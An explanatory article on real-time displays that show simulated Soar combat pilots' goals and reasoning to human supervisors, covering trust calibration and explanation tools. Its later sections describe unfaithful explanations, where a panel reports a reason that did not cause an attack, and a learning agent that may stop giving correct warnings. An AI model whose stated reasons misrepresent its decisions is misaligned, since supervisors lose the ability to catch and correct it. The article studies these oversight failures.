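# Situation awareness panels: showing people the reasoning of cognitive agents in real time

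## Cognitive agents, situation awareness and calibrated trust

A situation awareness panel is a display that shows, while an artificial agent runs, what the agent perceives, which goals it is pursuing and why it chose its current action. Soar Technology, a company in Ann Arbor, Michigan, built one for simulated combat pilots in the early 2000s and named it the Situational Awareness Panel (SAP). Those pilots are cognitive agents, programs that perceive, hold goals and choose actions through an explicit reasoning process, often modelled on human thinking. Designers of such displays hope that if users, the people who watch or supervise the agent, can see its reasoning, they will rely on it when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong.

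Suppose a simulated fighter pilot is patrolling near an airfield in a training exercise, with orders to intercept any enemy aircraft that approaches. A second aircraft appears at long range and the pilot turns toward it. The user, who sees only an icon changing heading on a map, cannot tell whether the pilot identified the aircraft as an enemy or skipped that step and treated every radar contact as hostile. Even if the aircraft is an enemy, a pilot that skipped identification would be right only by luck, and the same reasoning would later send it after a friendly aircraft.

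### How a Soar agent chooses an action

A cognitive architecture is the fixed set of memory systems and decision steps on which developers build cognitive agents. One example is Soar, which dates from the early 1980s. *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) describes Soar and ACT-R as the two oldest and most widely used cognitive architectures. All Soar agents share the same architecture, and the knowledge they acquire from their developers or by learning makes one agent a fighter pilot and another a household robot.

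Working memory holds the agent's current sensor data, its active goals and the intermediate results of its reasoning. Most of this is symbolic, so a person can read an entry, which might mean "this contact is hostile". Knowledge of how to do things is stored as rules, each of which makes a change when its conditions match working memory. The agent acts through Soar operators, which are unrelated to human operators. A Soar operator can be internal, such as adding two numbers, or external, such as turning a robot. Some rules propose Soar operators, others evaluate the proposals, and others carry out the selected one. Many rule-based systems combine these steps in a single rule. Soar's separation of them makes the agent's choices easier to explain, because the alternatives it considered are in memory alongside the one it took.

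Soar works in a repeating decision cycle. Suppose the pilot has committed to intercepting the approaching aircraft and needs to get into position to fire. One cycle, somewhat simplified, runs as follows.

1. Input. The latest radar data on the enemy's position, heading and speed enter working memory.
2. Elaboration. Every rule that matches the situation fires, many of them in parallel. Some draw conclusions from the raw data, for example that the enemy is still out of missile range. Others propose Soar operators, here "turn to a new heading" and "hold the present heading". Others again compare the proposals and record preferences, such as that turning is better than holding. A preference can also reject a proposal outright or give it a numerical value.
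3. Selection. Once no more rules fire, a fixed procedure reads the preferences and selects the turn.
4. Application. Rules that match the selected Soar operator write a command for the new heading.
5. Output. Soar sends the command to the simulated aircraft, and the next cycle begins with fresh radar data.

The conclusions and preferences from the elaboration phase last only while the conditions behind them hold. If the enemy turns away, the rule that proposed the pursuit no longer matches and Soar deletes the proposal. Soar does not automatically delete the changes that application rules make, so a command can remain after the reasons for it are gone. If a user asks a minute later why the pilot turned, those reasons may no longer be in memory.

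The pilot's commitment to an intercept, where the example began, is itself a Soar operator. An intercept is too large for a single rule to carry out. When the agent lacks the knowledge to apply a selected Soar operator directly, Soar registers what Laird calls an impasse and opens a substate, a workspace for a subgoal, in which smaller Soar operators carry it out. The pilot's turn can sit at the bottom of a stack of such goals: carry out the mission, intercept the enemy, use a missile, reach a position from which the missile can hit, gain some sideways distance from the enemy's line of flight, turn. Reading up the stack shows the purpose of the turn. It also explains why the pilot steers to one side of the enemy, which would puzzle someone with only a map because it looks like bad aim.

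Impasses also arise when the agent has no proposals, or has several and insufficient grounds for choosing among them. Some impasses are routine. One occurs when an action takes time to finish in the outside world, and the agent then usually waits. A user who saw only the word "impasse" on a screen could easily mistake this delay for a failure.

### TacAir-Soar and the people who supervised it

The simulated pilots ran on TacAir-Soar, a rule-based program that Jones, Laird and colleagues (1999) describe in *Automated intelligent pilots for combat flight simulation*. It could fly most of the US military's fixed-wing missions. In a 1997 training exercise, the Synthetic Theater of War, it flew all the US fixed-wing aircraft for 48 continuous hours.

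Earlier computer-generated forces were semi-automated, with a person making the decisions that called for judgement and software doing the rest. TacAir-Soar pilots made those decisions themselves. Given a mission, they reacted to threats, coordinated with one another and talked to humans over simulated radio. People redirected them by radio or data link, as they would a real crew. This saved labour, but it also removed the person who would have known why an aircraft had just turned.

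Nielsen, Smoot and Dennison's *Participation of TacAir-Soar in RoadRunner and Coyote Exercises at Air Force Research* describes two 1998 exercises that illustrate this difficulty. In the first, RoadRunner, TacAir-Soar flew more than 200 sorties in five days beside human pilots in simulators. For two days its aircraft scored more air-to-air kills than the trainees did. This was partly a problem, because aircraft with orders to bomb airfields or suppress air defences were too busy chasing enemy fighters to do so. The trainees then improved, and by the end of the week the TacAir-Soar aircraft almost always reached their targets. Anyone who judged the agents by their kill count would have drawn the wrong conclusion both early in the week and at the end.

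A human pilot who had lost his flight leader once joined up with a TacAir-Soar aircraft by mistake and followed it for some distance. Nielsen and colleagues count this in the program's favour because the Air Force wanted synthetic pilots that nobody could tell from human ones. However, the pilot's mistake is little evidence of whether the aircraft was flying that way for good reasons.

In Coyote, the second exercise, a human flight leader whose grasp of the radio vocabulary was imprecise lost sight of his synthetic wingman and ordered it to turn to heading 270. The wingman acknowledged the call, asked him to authenticate himself and flew straight on. It was following a procedure that required it to verify directives it did not recognize, but to the leader this might have looked like a malfunction.

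The developers could already check the agents' behavior in several ways. They had linked each rule to the military doctrine and expert interviews behind it, they could inspect the decision process while the program ran, and they had experts watch the results. After the 1998 exercises, the experts asked to see more, because they could not tell from a list of the system's inputs how the pilot had interpreted those inputs before it decided. Soar Technology developed the SAP to show that interpretation.

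Taylor, Knudsen and Holt (2006) write in *Explaining Agent Behavior* that synthetic forces are expensive to develop and use partly because their behavior is "inscrutable to non-developer users". They note that complex systems tend to fail their users either by revealing little about their behavior or by revealing everything in the system's own terms, which makes them even harder to work with. A printout of a Soar agent's working memory would fail in the second way, because a flight instructor would need to know Soar to use it.

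### The agent's awareness and the user's

The term situation awareness comes from the study of human performance, especially in military aviation. The standard definition, by the engineer Mica Endsley, distinguishes three levels. Level 1 is perception of the elements in the environment, level 2 is comprehension of what they mean together, and level 3 is projection of what will happen next. At level 1, the pilot near the airfield sees a radar contact at a certain range and heading. At level 2, the pilot understands that the contact is an enemy fighter on its way to attack. At level 3, the pilot works out that it will reach the airfield in a few minutes unless someone stops it.

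Researchers have never fully agreed on what situation awareness means. The National Research Council's *Situation Awareness* (1998), a chapter in a book on modelling soldiers' behavior, collects nine definitions. In one, the researchers Nadine Sarter and David Woods call the phrase just a label for a variety of mental activities. Soldiers often use it more narrowly, to mean knowing where friendly and enemy forces are. The chapter also distinguishes situation awareness, a state of knowledge, from situation assessment, the process of reaching that state. A panel that lists only what an agent currently believes shows the state, but a user also needs to see some of the process to judge whether the pilot was right for the right reason.

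For a supervised agent, situation awareness covers at least two things. One is the agent's awareness of the world, which Laird says working memory maintains. The other is the user's awareness of the agent, which means understanding what it perceives, what its goals are and what it will do next. Either can be good while the other is poor. If the pilot agent mistakes an airliner for a bomber, its awareness of the world is poor, but a user who reads "contact: hostile bomber" on a panel has an accurate awareness of the agent. Conversely, the agent may have everything right while a user who sees only the map has no idea what it is doing.

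A panel directly affects the user's awareness of the agent, but it does not correct the agent's mistakes or, by itself, expose them. To recognise "hostile bomber" as an error, the user must know from another source that the aircraft is an airliner, or at least notice that the pilot reached its conclusion without checking. The benefit of a panel therefore depends on what the user already knows about the world. A user who knows no more than the agent may see the agent's false belief clearly and have no reason to doubt it.

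### Trust, reliance and the case for showing the reasoning

Understanding an agent helps a supervisor mainly in deciding whether to let it carry on. The usual vocabulary for that decision comes from Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), which reviews research on trust between people and its extension to machines. They define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance, by contrast, is a behavior, such as accepting, checking or overriding the agent's decision.

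The distinction matters because people do not always act on their trust. Lee and See place trust in a chain that runs from beliefs to attitudes to intentions to actions. Workload, lack of time and users' confidence in their own skill also affect what they do. A supervisor who distrusts the pilot near the airfield may still let the turn stand because four other aircraft need attention. How often users override an agent is therefore an uncertain measure of how much they trust it.

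Misuse is relying on automation when one should not, as the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did when they did not step in after an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Disuse is rejecting automation that would have helped, as workers in some paper mills did with automated controllers. Lee and See, who take both terms from earlier work by Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley, trace misuse and disuse in part to a mismatch between trust and what the automation can do. Trust calibration is how well trust matches the system's capabilities. Overtrust is trust that exceeds those capabilities, and distrust is trust that falls short of them.

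Trust that is calibrated on average can still be wrong in particular conditions. Lee and See add resolution, which is how finely trust varies with capability, and specificity, which is whether trust attaches to particular functions or to the system as a whole. Suppose a simulated pilot picks the right target 95 times in 100 in clear conditions and 60 times in 100 when the enemy jams its radar. A user who expects it to be right about 80 percent of the time everywhere may be close to the truth overall, but will interfere too much in clear conditions and too little under jamming. Showing the user an overall success rate would not correct this, but a display that showed the pilot working from a broken radar track might.

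That is the main argument for showing reasoning as well as results, but it has a gap. Lee and See hold that trust rests on information about an automated system's purpose, process and performance. A reasoning display mostly supplies information about process, or how the agent reaches its decisions. It tells users less about performance, because they can follow every step of an argument without learning how often arguments of that sort fail. For the display to improve calibration, users have to infer reliability from reasoning, and they may do this badly.

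In *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, a US Army Research Laboratory report, Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) state the hypothesis in a testable form. They define agent transparency as how well an interface lets a user understand an agent's intent, reasoning, performance and future plans. They hypothesize that more transparency leads to better-calibrated trust, which leads to better decisions about when to use the agent and, in turn, better performance. They classify these decisions by whether the agent was right and what the user did.

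| | User accepts the decision | User overrides it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent is right | Proper use | Disuse |
| Agent is wrong | Misuse | Proper disuse |

They also list an outcome in which the user overrides a wrong decision with another wrong one. A panel can help a supervisor see that the pilot is chasing an airliner without helping them decide where to send the pilot instead.

Chen and colleagues say they do not expect trust to rise with transparency. If the agent is unreliable, a user who sees more of its reasoning should trust it less. Their hypothesis therefore differs from the idea that explanations reassure people. A display that made users more willing to accept everything would reduce disuse but increase misuse, and it would still look like an improvement if the agent were nearly always right. Researchers can distinguish calibration from reassurance only if the agent is sometimes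 wrong and they count misuse and disuse separately. They also have to account for workload because, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, a more transparent interface gives the user more to read.

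## How a panel reads and displays the state of a running agent

Soar Technology built the SAP with VISTA, the Visualization Toolkit for Agents, a Java library for displaying what an agent is doing. The company presented VISTA at a conference in 2002, but much of the published detail about how it works comes from later papers. In 2004, researchers at Pennsylvania State University described VISTA and CaDaDis, a charting tool they had built on top of it. Taylor and colleagues described VISTA again in 2006, when they extended the SAP to answer questions.

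Soar Technology had already attached simpler tools to its simulated pilots. Nielsen, Koss and colleagues describe one, the Radio Log, in *Communication with Intelligent Agents*. A user could attach it to any pilot and read a running history of the radio messages that pilot had sent and received, with one text screen for each frequency. The messages were in plain English but revealed little about the pilot's reasoning, because the simulated pilots, like real military pilots, kept radio traffic to a minimum to reduce the chance of the enemy detecting them. When the leader turns, for example, the wingman follows, and neither announces it.

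### From the agent's memory to the screen

Early displays for Soar ran inside the same program as the agent. *CaDaDis* (Tor, Ritter and colleagues, 2004) reports that some users complained that drawing the display slowed the agent by taking processor time from it. VISTA runs the display as a separate program that receives messages from the agent.

A separate program cannot read an agent's working memory, so the agent or its architecture has to report changes there. In Soar, a developer can add rules to do this, such as one that detects a newly selected operator and reports its name. CaDaDis comes with a file of such rules that can report the operators of any Soar agent. To connect ACT-R, the developers instead modified a function in the architecture so that it sends a report each time a rule fires.

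Each report travels as a line of text through a socket, a channel that lets two programs exchange data even if they are on different machines. Tor and colleagues give the format for CaDaDis, which without its optional parts is:

`root create T CDDObject S unique_id S tag S code F start F end`

This makes the display create a CDDObject, CaDaDis's general-purpose record of an event. S marks a text field and F a number field. The text fields hold an identifier, a common name for the event and the kind of action it was, and the number fields hold its start and end times. A developer can also list the earlier actions that this one depended on.

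The VISTA program, on the other side of the socket, turns the text back into a Java object and updates the screen. VISTA has ready-made classes, or code templates, for things that many kinds of agent deal with: goals, perceptions, events, time and other agents. Each class comes with a sample way of drawing its objects. Some classes are very simple. A Goal object holds the goal's name, and a Milestone object holds a completed event's name and the time the agent completed it. Developers can extend these classes or write new ones for whatever else their agent deals with.

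A panel built this way shows only the changes that someone arranged to report. If no rule reports the alternatives in the pilot's memory, the user sees a single course of action and may assume that the pilot considered nothing else.

VISTA also logs what the agent reports in a behavior trace, a time-stamped record of the agent's perceptions, goals and actions. A user can replay the trace through the same display, using a slider to move to any moment. This is particularly useful with simulated pilots because the simulation is not deterministic. Small differences in timing can change what happens, so a user who notices a strange turn may never see it again by rerunning the exercise. The trace also preserves reasons that Soar has since deleted from memory, if a rule reported them at the time.

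### What the SAP shows

The military simulation software in which the pilots flew had its own map display, which showed each aircraft's position, altitude, speed, heading and weapons, but not what the pilot perceived, wanted or had decided. The SAP put both kinds of information on one screen. Some of its elements would suit almost any agent, and Soar Technology added others for air combat.

| Element | What the user sees | Where it applies |
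|---|---|---|
| Goals | The goals the pilot is pursuing, from the whole mission down to the current step | Most agents |
| Milestones | The stages of the mission that the pilot has completed | Most agents |
| Time sliders | Any earlier moment in the log | Most agents |
| Routes | The waypoints the pilot is to fly through | Agents that travel |
| Contacts | Friendly and enemy aircraft, with range, bearing, altitude, speed and heading | Air combat |
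| Radar | The contacts as they lie around the pilot's aircraft | Air combat |
| Weapons | The missiles the pilot has left | Air combat |

The question-answering version of the SAP added another air-combat display, which shows a missile's launch acceptability region, the area from which the pilot can fire it with a good chance of a hit. The region appears as a green polygon around the target, and its shape depends on the direction the target is facing and the missile the pilot has selected. A user who sees the pilot steer to one side of an enemy can then tell that it is heading for a firing position. The list of goals also shows this, but the user has to know what the goal "get-missile-lar" means.

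### One intercept on the panel

*Agents that Learn to Explain Themselves* (Johnson, 1994) describes an intercept by a TacAir-Soar pilot in enough detail to trace it from the pilot's memory to the screen. The pilot is flying a patrol loop when its radar picks up an unknown aircraft. An E-2C, an aircraft that scans the airspace for the fighters, confirms that the unknown aircraft is hostile. The pilot closes in, destroys it with a missile and returns to its patrol.

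Johnson's work predates the SAP, but it gives the names of the entries in the pilot's working memory. One entry, `roe-achieved`, refers to the rules of engagement, the conditions under which a pilot has permission to attack. Together, the entry names and the SAP's displays suggest roughly the following sequence.

| Event | Change in working memory | Report to the panel | Change on the screen |
|---|---|---|---|
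| Radar picks up the aircraft | `contact` is set to yes | A new contact, with its range, bearing and altitude | An icon appears on the radar |
| The E-2C confirms that it is hostile | `intention` is set to known-hostile and `roe-achieved` to yes | An update to the contact | The icon changes to an enemy aircraft |
| The pilot commits to an intercept and chooses a path | An intercept goal appears and `intercept-geometry-selected` is set to yes | A new goal | "Intercept" appears under "execute mission" |
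| The pilot starts to use its weapons | Soar selects the Soar operator Employ-Weapons | A new goal | "Employ weapons" appears under "intercept" |
| The missile destroys the enemy | The contact and the goals that depended on it go | Their removal, a milestone and a lower missile count | The icon and both goals disappear |

In the CaDaDis format, the report that the pilot had started to use its weapons might read:

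`root create T CDDObject S op31 S employ-weapons-1 S employ-weapons F 412.00 F 412.05`

The event begins 412 seconds into the run and lasts 50 milliseconds, the length that CaDaDis assumes by default for one Soar decision cycle.

The user can now see that the pilot is about to attack as part of an intercept. The user can also see whether the attack is justified, but only if the developers chose to report enough detail. In Johnson's example, the pilot concluded that it had satisfied the rules of engagement because it knew the aircraft was hostile, had identified it electronically and had confirmation from the E-2C. If the pilot reports only this conclusion, the panel looks the same whether or not the pilot identified the aircraft. The developers therefore have to anticipate which steps a pilot might skip and add rules that report those steps.

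### Charting a run with CaDaDis

The SAP shows goals and contacts at a single moment. To find a pattern in a long run, a user would have to replay the log and remember what came before. CaDaDis (Categorical Data Display) puts the whole run on one chart. Time runs from left to right, and each row stands for a category, usually a rule or a Soar operator. Each time the agent fires that rule or selects that operator, a mark appears in its row, and by default a line connects it to the previous mark.

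Tor, Haynes and colleagues, in *Categorical Data Displays Generated from Three Architectures Illustrate Their Behavior*, tried the tool on the demonstration programs that come with Soar. One of them attempts the 8-puzzle, in which the player puts eight numbered tiles in order on a three-by-three board by sliding them one at a time into the empty space. The program has two operators, one that evaluates the possible moves and one that moves a tile. When the researchers charted these, the line mostly went back and forth between the two rows. That pattern would appear whether the program was making good progress or was stuck.

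They then charted which tile the program moved, using one extra Soar rule and a function in the scripting language Tcl to extract the tile from each move and send it to the display. They also gave the program a starting arrangement that has no solution. The chart had a row for each tile and showed the program repeating the same patterns of moves. One row stayed empty, which revealed that the program had labelled the blank space as tile 3.

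How useful a chart was depended on what its rows represented. Tor and colleagues also tried charting the direction of each move, with rows for north, south, east and west, and found the chart useless. They had picked an unsolvable puzzle to see cycles, so they knew what to look for. A user who did not suspect a problem might have looked at the chart of Soar operators and concluded that nothing was wrong.

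A repeating pattern does not always mean that something is wrong. One ACT-R program the researchers charted repeatedly subtracts seven, starting from a four-digit number, so its chart should repeat. In a simple tank game, a long flat line meant that the agent was waiting for an opponent to come into view. The Tower of Hanoi program, which moves disks between pegs, has only one Soar operator, and its chart showed almost nothing until the researchers could add details such as which disk had moved.

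CaDaDis charts what the agent did but not the alternatives it considered. In 2004 its developers were working on a version that would show these too, drawing a dashed line while a Soar operator was only proposed and a solid line once Soar had selected it.

Connecting an agent to CaDaDis took little time. Tor and colleagues estimate that an expert programmer needs about an afternoon to add support for an architecture they already know, and that a typical graduate student needs about an hour to connect a new program in a supported architecture. Connecting Jess, another rule-based system, took three hours, including the time to write a reusable interface. The estimates come from the tool's own developers and apply to simple charts of named events. A panel like the SAP also needs its own radar, weapons and contact displays, and someone has to decide what each should show. Even CaDaDis required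 an extension to VISTA, which had no classes for this kind of chart.

### Where raw traces fall short

The names in a trace are often obscure because developers choose them for their own use. Johnson's paper presents Debrief, a program that describes a TacAir-Soar pilot's decisions in English. Most of a sample mission summary is readable, but in one line Debrief writes that the pilot "performed a maintain-ta", using the developers' label without explaining it. The "ta" appears to stand for target aspect, which describes how the enemy aircraft is oriented relative to the pilot. Developers can fix this by writing a plain description for every name, but they then have to update the descriptions as the agent changes.

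Traces also contain too much detail. More than 6,000 rules fire in a typical TacAir-Soar run, and Johnson argues that explanations based on lists of rule firings tend to fail because they are full of implementation details. The SAP avoids most of these details by showing goals and contacts instead of rules. However, its designers decide in advance what to leave out, and they may leave out a step that a user needs to see.

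A more detailed display is usually tied more closely to a particular agent. Tor and colleagues warn that these ties can make a system hard to maintain, since a change to the agent may break the display. They therefore kept CaDaDis simple, with one type of object that can represent any event. It works with very different agents but has no specific representation of missiles or radar contacts. The SAP has these, but it would need much more work before it could display anything other than air combat. The closest tie comes from putting the explaining program inside the agent, as Johnson did with Debrief. Taylor and colleagues report that this gave Debrief direct access to the agent's reasoning but hindered the agent's performance.

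Even with better names and filters, the panel would not show the purpose behind much of what the agent does. A list of goals shows that the pilot is using its weapons as part of an intercept, but not why it must choose a path before it may use them. A developer chose that order, probably on an expert's advice, and the reason may not appear anywhere in the agent's memory. Taylor and colleagues compared behavior traces with the questions users had asked in earlier studies and concluded that the traces were not enough, because they left out information such as why the agent had selected a goal and how it knew what it claimed to know. In the question-answering version of the SAP, Taylor and colleagues supplied some of this information from outside the agent.

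### A cockpit display for an agent that learns

More recent work pairs Soar agents with human pilots in civil aviation. In *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams*, Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues (2021) designed an agent for small aircraft that fly over cities. It acts as a crew member and advises the pilot, who has the final say. The researchers chose Soar partly because it can learn and partly because its rules take a logical form that suits mathematical verification.

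*Design and Validation of Learning Aware HMI For Learning-Enabled Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Ganeriwala, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes an extended version of this agent with a display that shows what it has learned. Co-author Randolph Jones of Soar Technology had also worked on VISTA. The agent monitors position data from GPS, lidar (which measures distances with a laser) and an inertial measurement unit (IMU), which tracks the aircraft's own motion. Tall buildings can make GPS unreliable, so the agent checks whether the three positions disagree.

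The pilot sees a marker for each sensor on a map, which makes the size of a disagreement easy to judge. Two markers might be in the same building, a block apart or on opposite sides of town. Unlike a list of the agent's beliefs, the map lets the pilot check the three positions against the view from the cockpit if the agent reports that GPS has failed.

A bar next to the map shows how serious the error is. The agent never warns the pilot about errors in the normal range and always warns about those in the most serious range. At the two levels in between, it learns whether the pilot wants a warning, receiving a reward when the pilot accepts one and a penalty when the pilot rejects one. The bar is red at the levels where the agent has learned to warn and green where it has learned not to. If the pilot does not answer within five seconds, the agent can switch to a more reliable sensor by itself,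 as long as the error is within a safety threshold.

A more detailed screen shows the scores behind these choices, but they are hard to interpret. On the example screen, the option to warn about low-level IMU errors has a score of 0.95, which Ganeriwala and colleagues take to mean that the agent is confident it should warn the pilot. However, in their table of pilot preferences, the pilot wants no warning about the IMU at either of the two intermediate levels. A pilot who saw that score could not tell whether the agent had learned incorrectly or had learned from someone with different preferences. A score is harder to question than a goal such as "intercept" because it combines many past rewards and penalties without showing any of them.

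The pilot's answers also change how the agent behaves later. If a busy pilot keeps rejecting correct warnings, the agent will learn to stop giving them at the two intermediate levels. The green parts of the bar would then show the agent's policy accurately, but a pilot would be wrong to take green to mean that the sensor was working well.

Ganeriwala and colleagues tested the system in the X-Plane flight simulator. For the learning trials they used a scripted pilot, a program that stood in for a pilot who wants a warning whenever the error reaches the second intermediate level. The agent learned to match the preferences it was given and could switch sensors without help. No human pilot used the display in these tests, so they don't show whether it helps pilots decide when to accept or reject a warning.

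## How the panel answers questions, and whether the answers helped users find errors

A user of the original SAP could see that a simulated pilot was pursuing the goal "get-missile-lar" but could not ask what the goal was for. In 2006, Taylor and colleagues presented a version of the panel that let users ask questions. They wanted people who had not built the pilots to be able to find out what a pilot was doing and why it was doing that instead of something else.

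Earlier explanation programs were mostly built for expert systems, which take in a case, such as a patient's test results, and return a conclusion. A simulated pilot perceives, plans and acts throughout a mission, so every question about it concerns a particular moment, and the right answer may change a few seconds later.

### What users ask

The designers already had some evidence about what people would ask, from Avraamides and Ritter's 2002 study of people using the original SAP. Taylor and colleagues treated the questions from that study as a baseline and added some kinds of explanation to answer them. Tor and colleagues cite the same study and a 2003 follow-up as evidence that modelers and subject experts want to know how a model is structured as well as how it works.

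Taylor and colleagues wanted to cover more than the questions that happened to come up in 2002, so they used seven categories from general research on question answering, which the computer scientist Wendy Lehnert began in the 1970s.

| Category | What the user wants to know | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Causal antecedent | What led to an event | Why did you fire your missile? |
| Goal orientation | What an action or goal is for | What is the purpose of the get-missile-lar goal? |
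| Enablement | What made an action possible | How were you able to fire the missile? |
| Expectational | Why something did not happen | Why didn't you fire your missile? |
| Concept completion | Who, what, where or when | Where is the enemy contact? |
| Quantification | How much or how many | How many missiles do you have? |
| Feature specification | A property of something | What is the range of the missile? |

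A program can answer the last three by looking up a value. The other four require it to connect facts in different ways. A pilot can fire when it has a missile left and an enemy in range, but both conditions may hold for a minute before it fires. An answer to "Why did you fire your missile?" should also mention what triggered the decision, perhaps that the enemy had turned toward the airfield, because someone needs both the conditions and the trigger to check whether the pilot acted for a good reason.

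### An agent that explains another agent

The new panel uses two agents. The performing agent is the simulated pilot, and the explanation agent is a separate program that follows the pilot's behavior trace and answers the user's questions. The explanation agent has no direct access to the pilot's rules or memory, so it has to reconstruct the reasons for a decision. Taylor and colleagues separated the agents so that the explanation agent could work with many kinds of performing agent, and they accepted that it would be a step removed from the pilot's actual reasoning. The approach resembles that of REX, an earlier program by Michael Wick and William Thompson that constructed explanations for expert systems after the fact.

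The explanation agent uses five sources of knowledge, and only one of them, the behavior trace, comes from the pilot. During an intercept, the trace might show that the pilot has an intercept goal and that the enemy is 12 kilometres away.

Domain knowledge describes air combat, regardless of which program is flying. It consists of simple statements, such as that a Sparrow is an air-to-air missile with a maximum range of 5 kilometres. Design knowledge describes how the developers organized this particular pilot. It includes the fact that "intercept" is a subgoal of "execute mission", the conditions that must hold before the pilot can take up a goal, and the developers' reasons for organizing the pilot this way. The explanation agent finds much of what the trace leaves out in this design knowledge.

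Display knowledge records what is on the screen and what each item represents, so the explanation agent can link an icon to an aircraft and the aircraft to the goals that concern it. Explanation knowledge covers how to assemble and present an answer.

Developers generally have to supply everything except the trace for each application. VISTA makes some assumptions about the form of this knowledge but none about its content. The framework could therefore support a panel for a household robot, but developers would first have to describe the household and the robot's design. If they later changed the robot without updating that description, the panel would keep giving fluent explanations of the old design.

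### From a click to a summary

Users ask questions by clicking, partly because Taylor and colleagues wanted to avoid the difficulty of interpreting typed English. A typical exchange runs as follows.

1. The user pauses the recording or moves the time slider to a moment of interest. The explanation agent combines the trace at that moment with its design and display knowledge and writes a situation summary, a short text about what the pilot perceives and which goals it is pursuing.
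2. The user clicks an enemy aircraft on the radar, or a link in the text. VISTA passes the selection to the explanation agent, which has its own record of the same aircraft.
3. The explanation agent searches its knowledge for anything a user could ask about that aircraft at that moment. It turns each property into a question by filling in a template, which produces "What is the altitude of this contact?" and similar questions. These appear as links in an object summary, along with the goals for which the aircraft matters.
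4. The user chooses a question. The explanation agent plans a response, which may combine text with instructions for the graphical display, such as to highlight an icon or zoom in until it is visible.
5. VISTA draws the result. A short answer appears beside the question and a longer one opens a new page.

Clicking a goal produces a fuller summary of the conditions that led the pilot to adopt it, the goal's purpose, the alternatives the pilot might have pursued, and why it is not pursuing them. The summary explains why the pilot adopted the goal mainly by listing preconditions, which blurs the distinction between causes and enabling conditions.

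Because users choose questions from a menu, they cannot ask one the program is unable to handle, but they can ask only what the developers prepared for. For example, a user may want to know whether the pilot checked an aircraft's identity by radio before attacking. If neither the trace nor the design knowledge mentions radio checks, that question never appears in the menu. Its absence could mean that the pilot made no check or that nobody thought to include radio checks.

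The panel also only accepts questions about the present. To ask about a turn the pilot made a minute ago, users have to move the slider back to that moment. They cannot ask what the pilot would do if the enemy turned away. Users can therefore learn what the agent perceives and how it understands the situation, but they have to predict its next move themselves.

### "Why didn't you fire your missile?"

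A behavior trace records events, so it has no entry for a missile that the pilot never fired. To answer this question, a program needs information about the pilot's option to fire and what firing would have required. Taylor and colleagues give the question as an example without printing an answer, but the parts of their system suggest how it could produce one.

Suppose the pilot has selected a Sparrow and is closing on an enemy 12 kilometres away. The user expected a shot and pauses the recording. According to the design knowledge, the pilot can fire during an intercept if four conditions hold: the target is hostile, the rules of engagement permit an attack, the pilot has a missile left and the target is within the missile's launch acceptability region. The explanation agent compares these conditions with the trace and finds that only the fourth fails, because the domain knowledge gives the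 Sparrow a range of 5 kilometres.

The answer might then read, "The target is outside the launch acceptability region of the selected missile. The pilot is manoeuvring to bring the target inside it." The explanation agent can also have VISTA draw the region around the target, so the user can check the answer by seeing that the pilot is still outside the region.

The user can also check the answer against the written description of the mission. If the description calls for a missile with a longer range, the user can see that the pilot is holding fire because it selected the wrong weapon. On a map, the pilot would just appear to be getting closer before it fired, which is normal.

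In other cases, either of two facts would explain why the pilot did not fire. For example, the target may be too far away, and the pilot may also have failed to identify it as hostile. If the panel mentioned only the distance, the user would expect a shot once the aircraft got closer and would be puzzled when none came.

Explaining why the pilot did not fire is harder when all four conditions hold. The pilot may have preferred another Soar operator, or a rule may contain a mistake. Testers cannot tell which from the trace unless the developers arranged for the pilot to report its preferences. It would be useful for the explanation agent to report that it can find no reason, because testers would then know where to look. If it always filled in a plausible reason, it would hide the fault.

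### When a reconstructed reason is wrong

Suppose the developers intended the pilot to attack only aircraft it had identified as hostile, but left that condition out of the rule that starts an attack. In a test, the pilot identifies an enemy fighter as hostile and then attacks it. The user asks what made the attack possible. The design knowledge lists identification as a precondition and the trace shows the pilot met it, so the explanation agent reports that the pilot attacked after confirming that the aircraft was hostile.

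Every fact in that answer is correct, but identification played no part in the decision. The pilot would have attacked an airliner in the same circumstances. The explanation is unfaithful, meaning that the displayed reason did not produce the action. It describes what the developers intended, and a user who relied on it would approve a dangerous pilot.

This difficulty is common to explanations that come from outside an agent. Harbers, Broekens and colleagues point out in *Guidelines for Developing Explainable Cognitive Models* that two models with different internal structures may behave the same way but generate different explanations. Someone who sees only the behavior cannot tell which explanation is right. A trace that includes goals and perceptions narrows the possibilities, but the correct pilot and the faulty one could still leave identical traces in this test.

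The Debrief program, which Johnson had built for TacAir-Soar twelve years earlier, would probably handle this case better because it tests reasons by rerunning the decision. After a mission, a user might select the statement "I started using my weapons" and ask Debrief to explain it. Debrief would then take these steps.

1. It recalls the contents of the pilot's working memory at the time of the decision. During the mission, Debrief has recorded each decision that the developers marked as explainable, along with whatever had changed in memory since the previous record.
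2. It disconnects the pilot's reasoning from the simulated aircraft and has the pilot's own rules make the decision again. If they select the same Soar operator, Employ-Weapons, the recalled memory is good enough to work with.
3. It removes one item from that memory and repeats the decision. If the rules now select something else, the item mattered. If they still select Employ-Weapons, Debrief leaves the item out of the explanation.
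4. It repeats this for other items. When an important item has several parts, as the record of an enemy aircraft does, Debrief tests the parts separately.

In Johnson's example this took seven reruns, two to establish that the enemy aircraft was relevant and five to identify which facts about it were relevant. Debrief then reported that the pilot had started to use its weapons because, among other things, it had chosen its intercept path and satisfied the rules of engagement. Debrief also reported that under slightly different circumstances the pilot might have flown toward the aircraft to reduce the distance.

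With the faulty pilot, removing the identification would not change the decision, so Debrief should leave it out of the explanation. An expert who expected it there would have a reason to investigate. Debrief also needs less preparation than the explanation agent. Developers have to describe what the pilot's working memory contains and mark the decisions users may ask about, but they don't have to specify how the pilot uses that memory to decide. Debrief infers this from the reruns and saves the results as new Soar rules, so similar questions take less work later.

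However, rerunning a decision can also give the wrong reasons. Johnson acknowledges that Debrief may miss a reason that depends on something being absent. If a pilot fires because there is no friendly aircraft nearby, working memory may contain nothing for Debrief to remove. Developers can avoid this by storing a value such as "unknown" when information is missing, but they have to do so in advance.

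Removing items one at a time misses both of two reasons when each is sufficient on its own. In Johnson's example, Debrief listed both the electronic identification and the E-2C's confirmation, which suggests that the pilot needed both before it could attack. If either had been enough, removing one would not have changed the conclusion, and Debrief would have listed neither.

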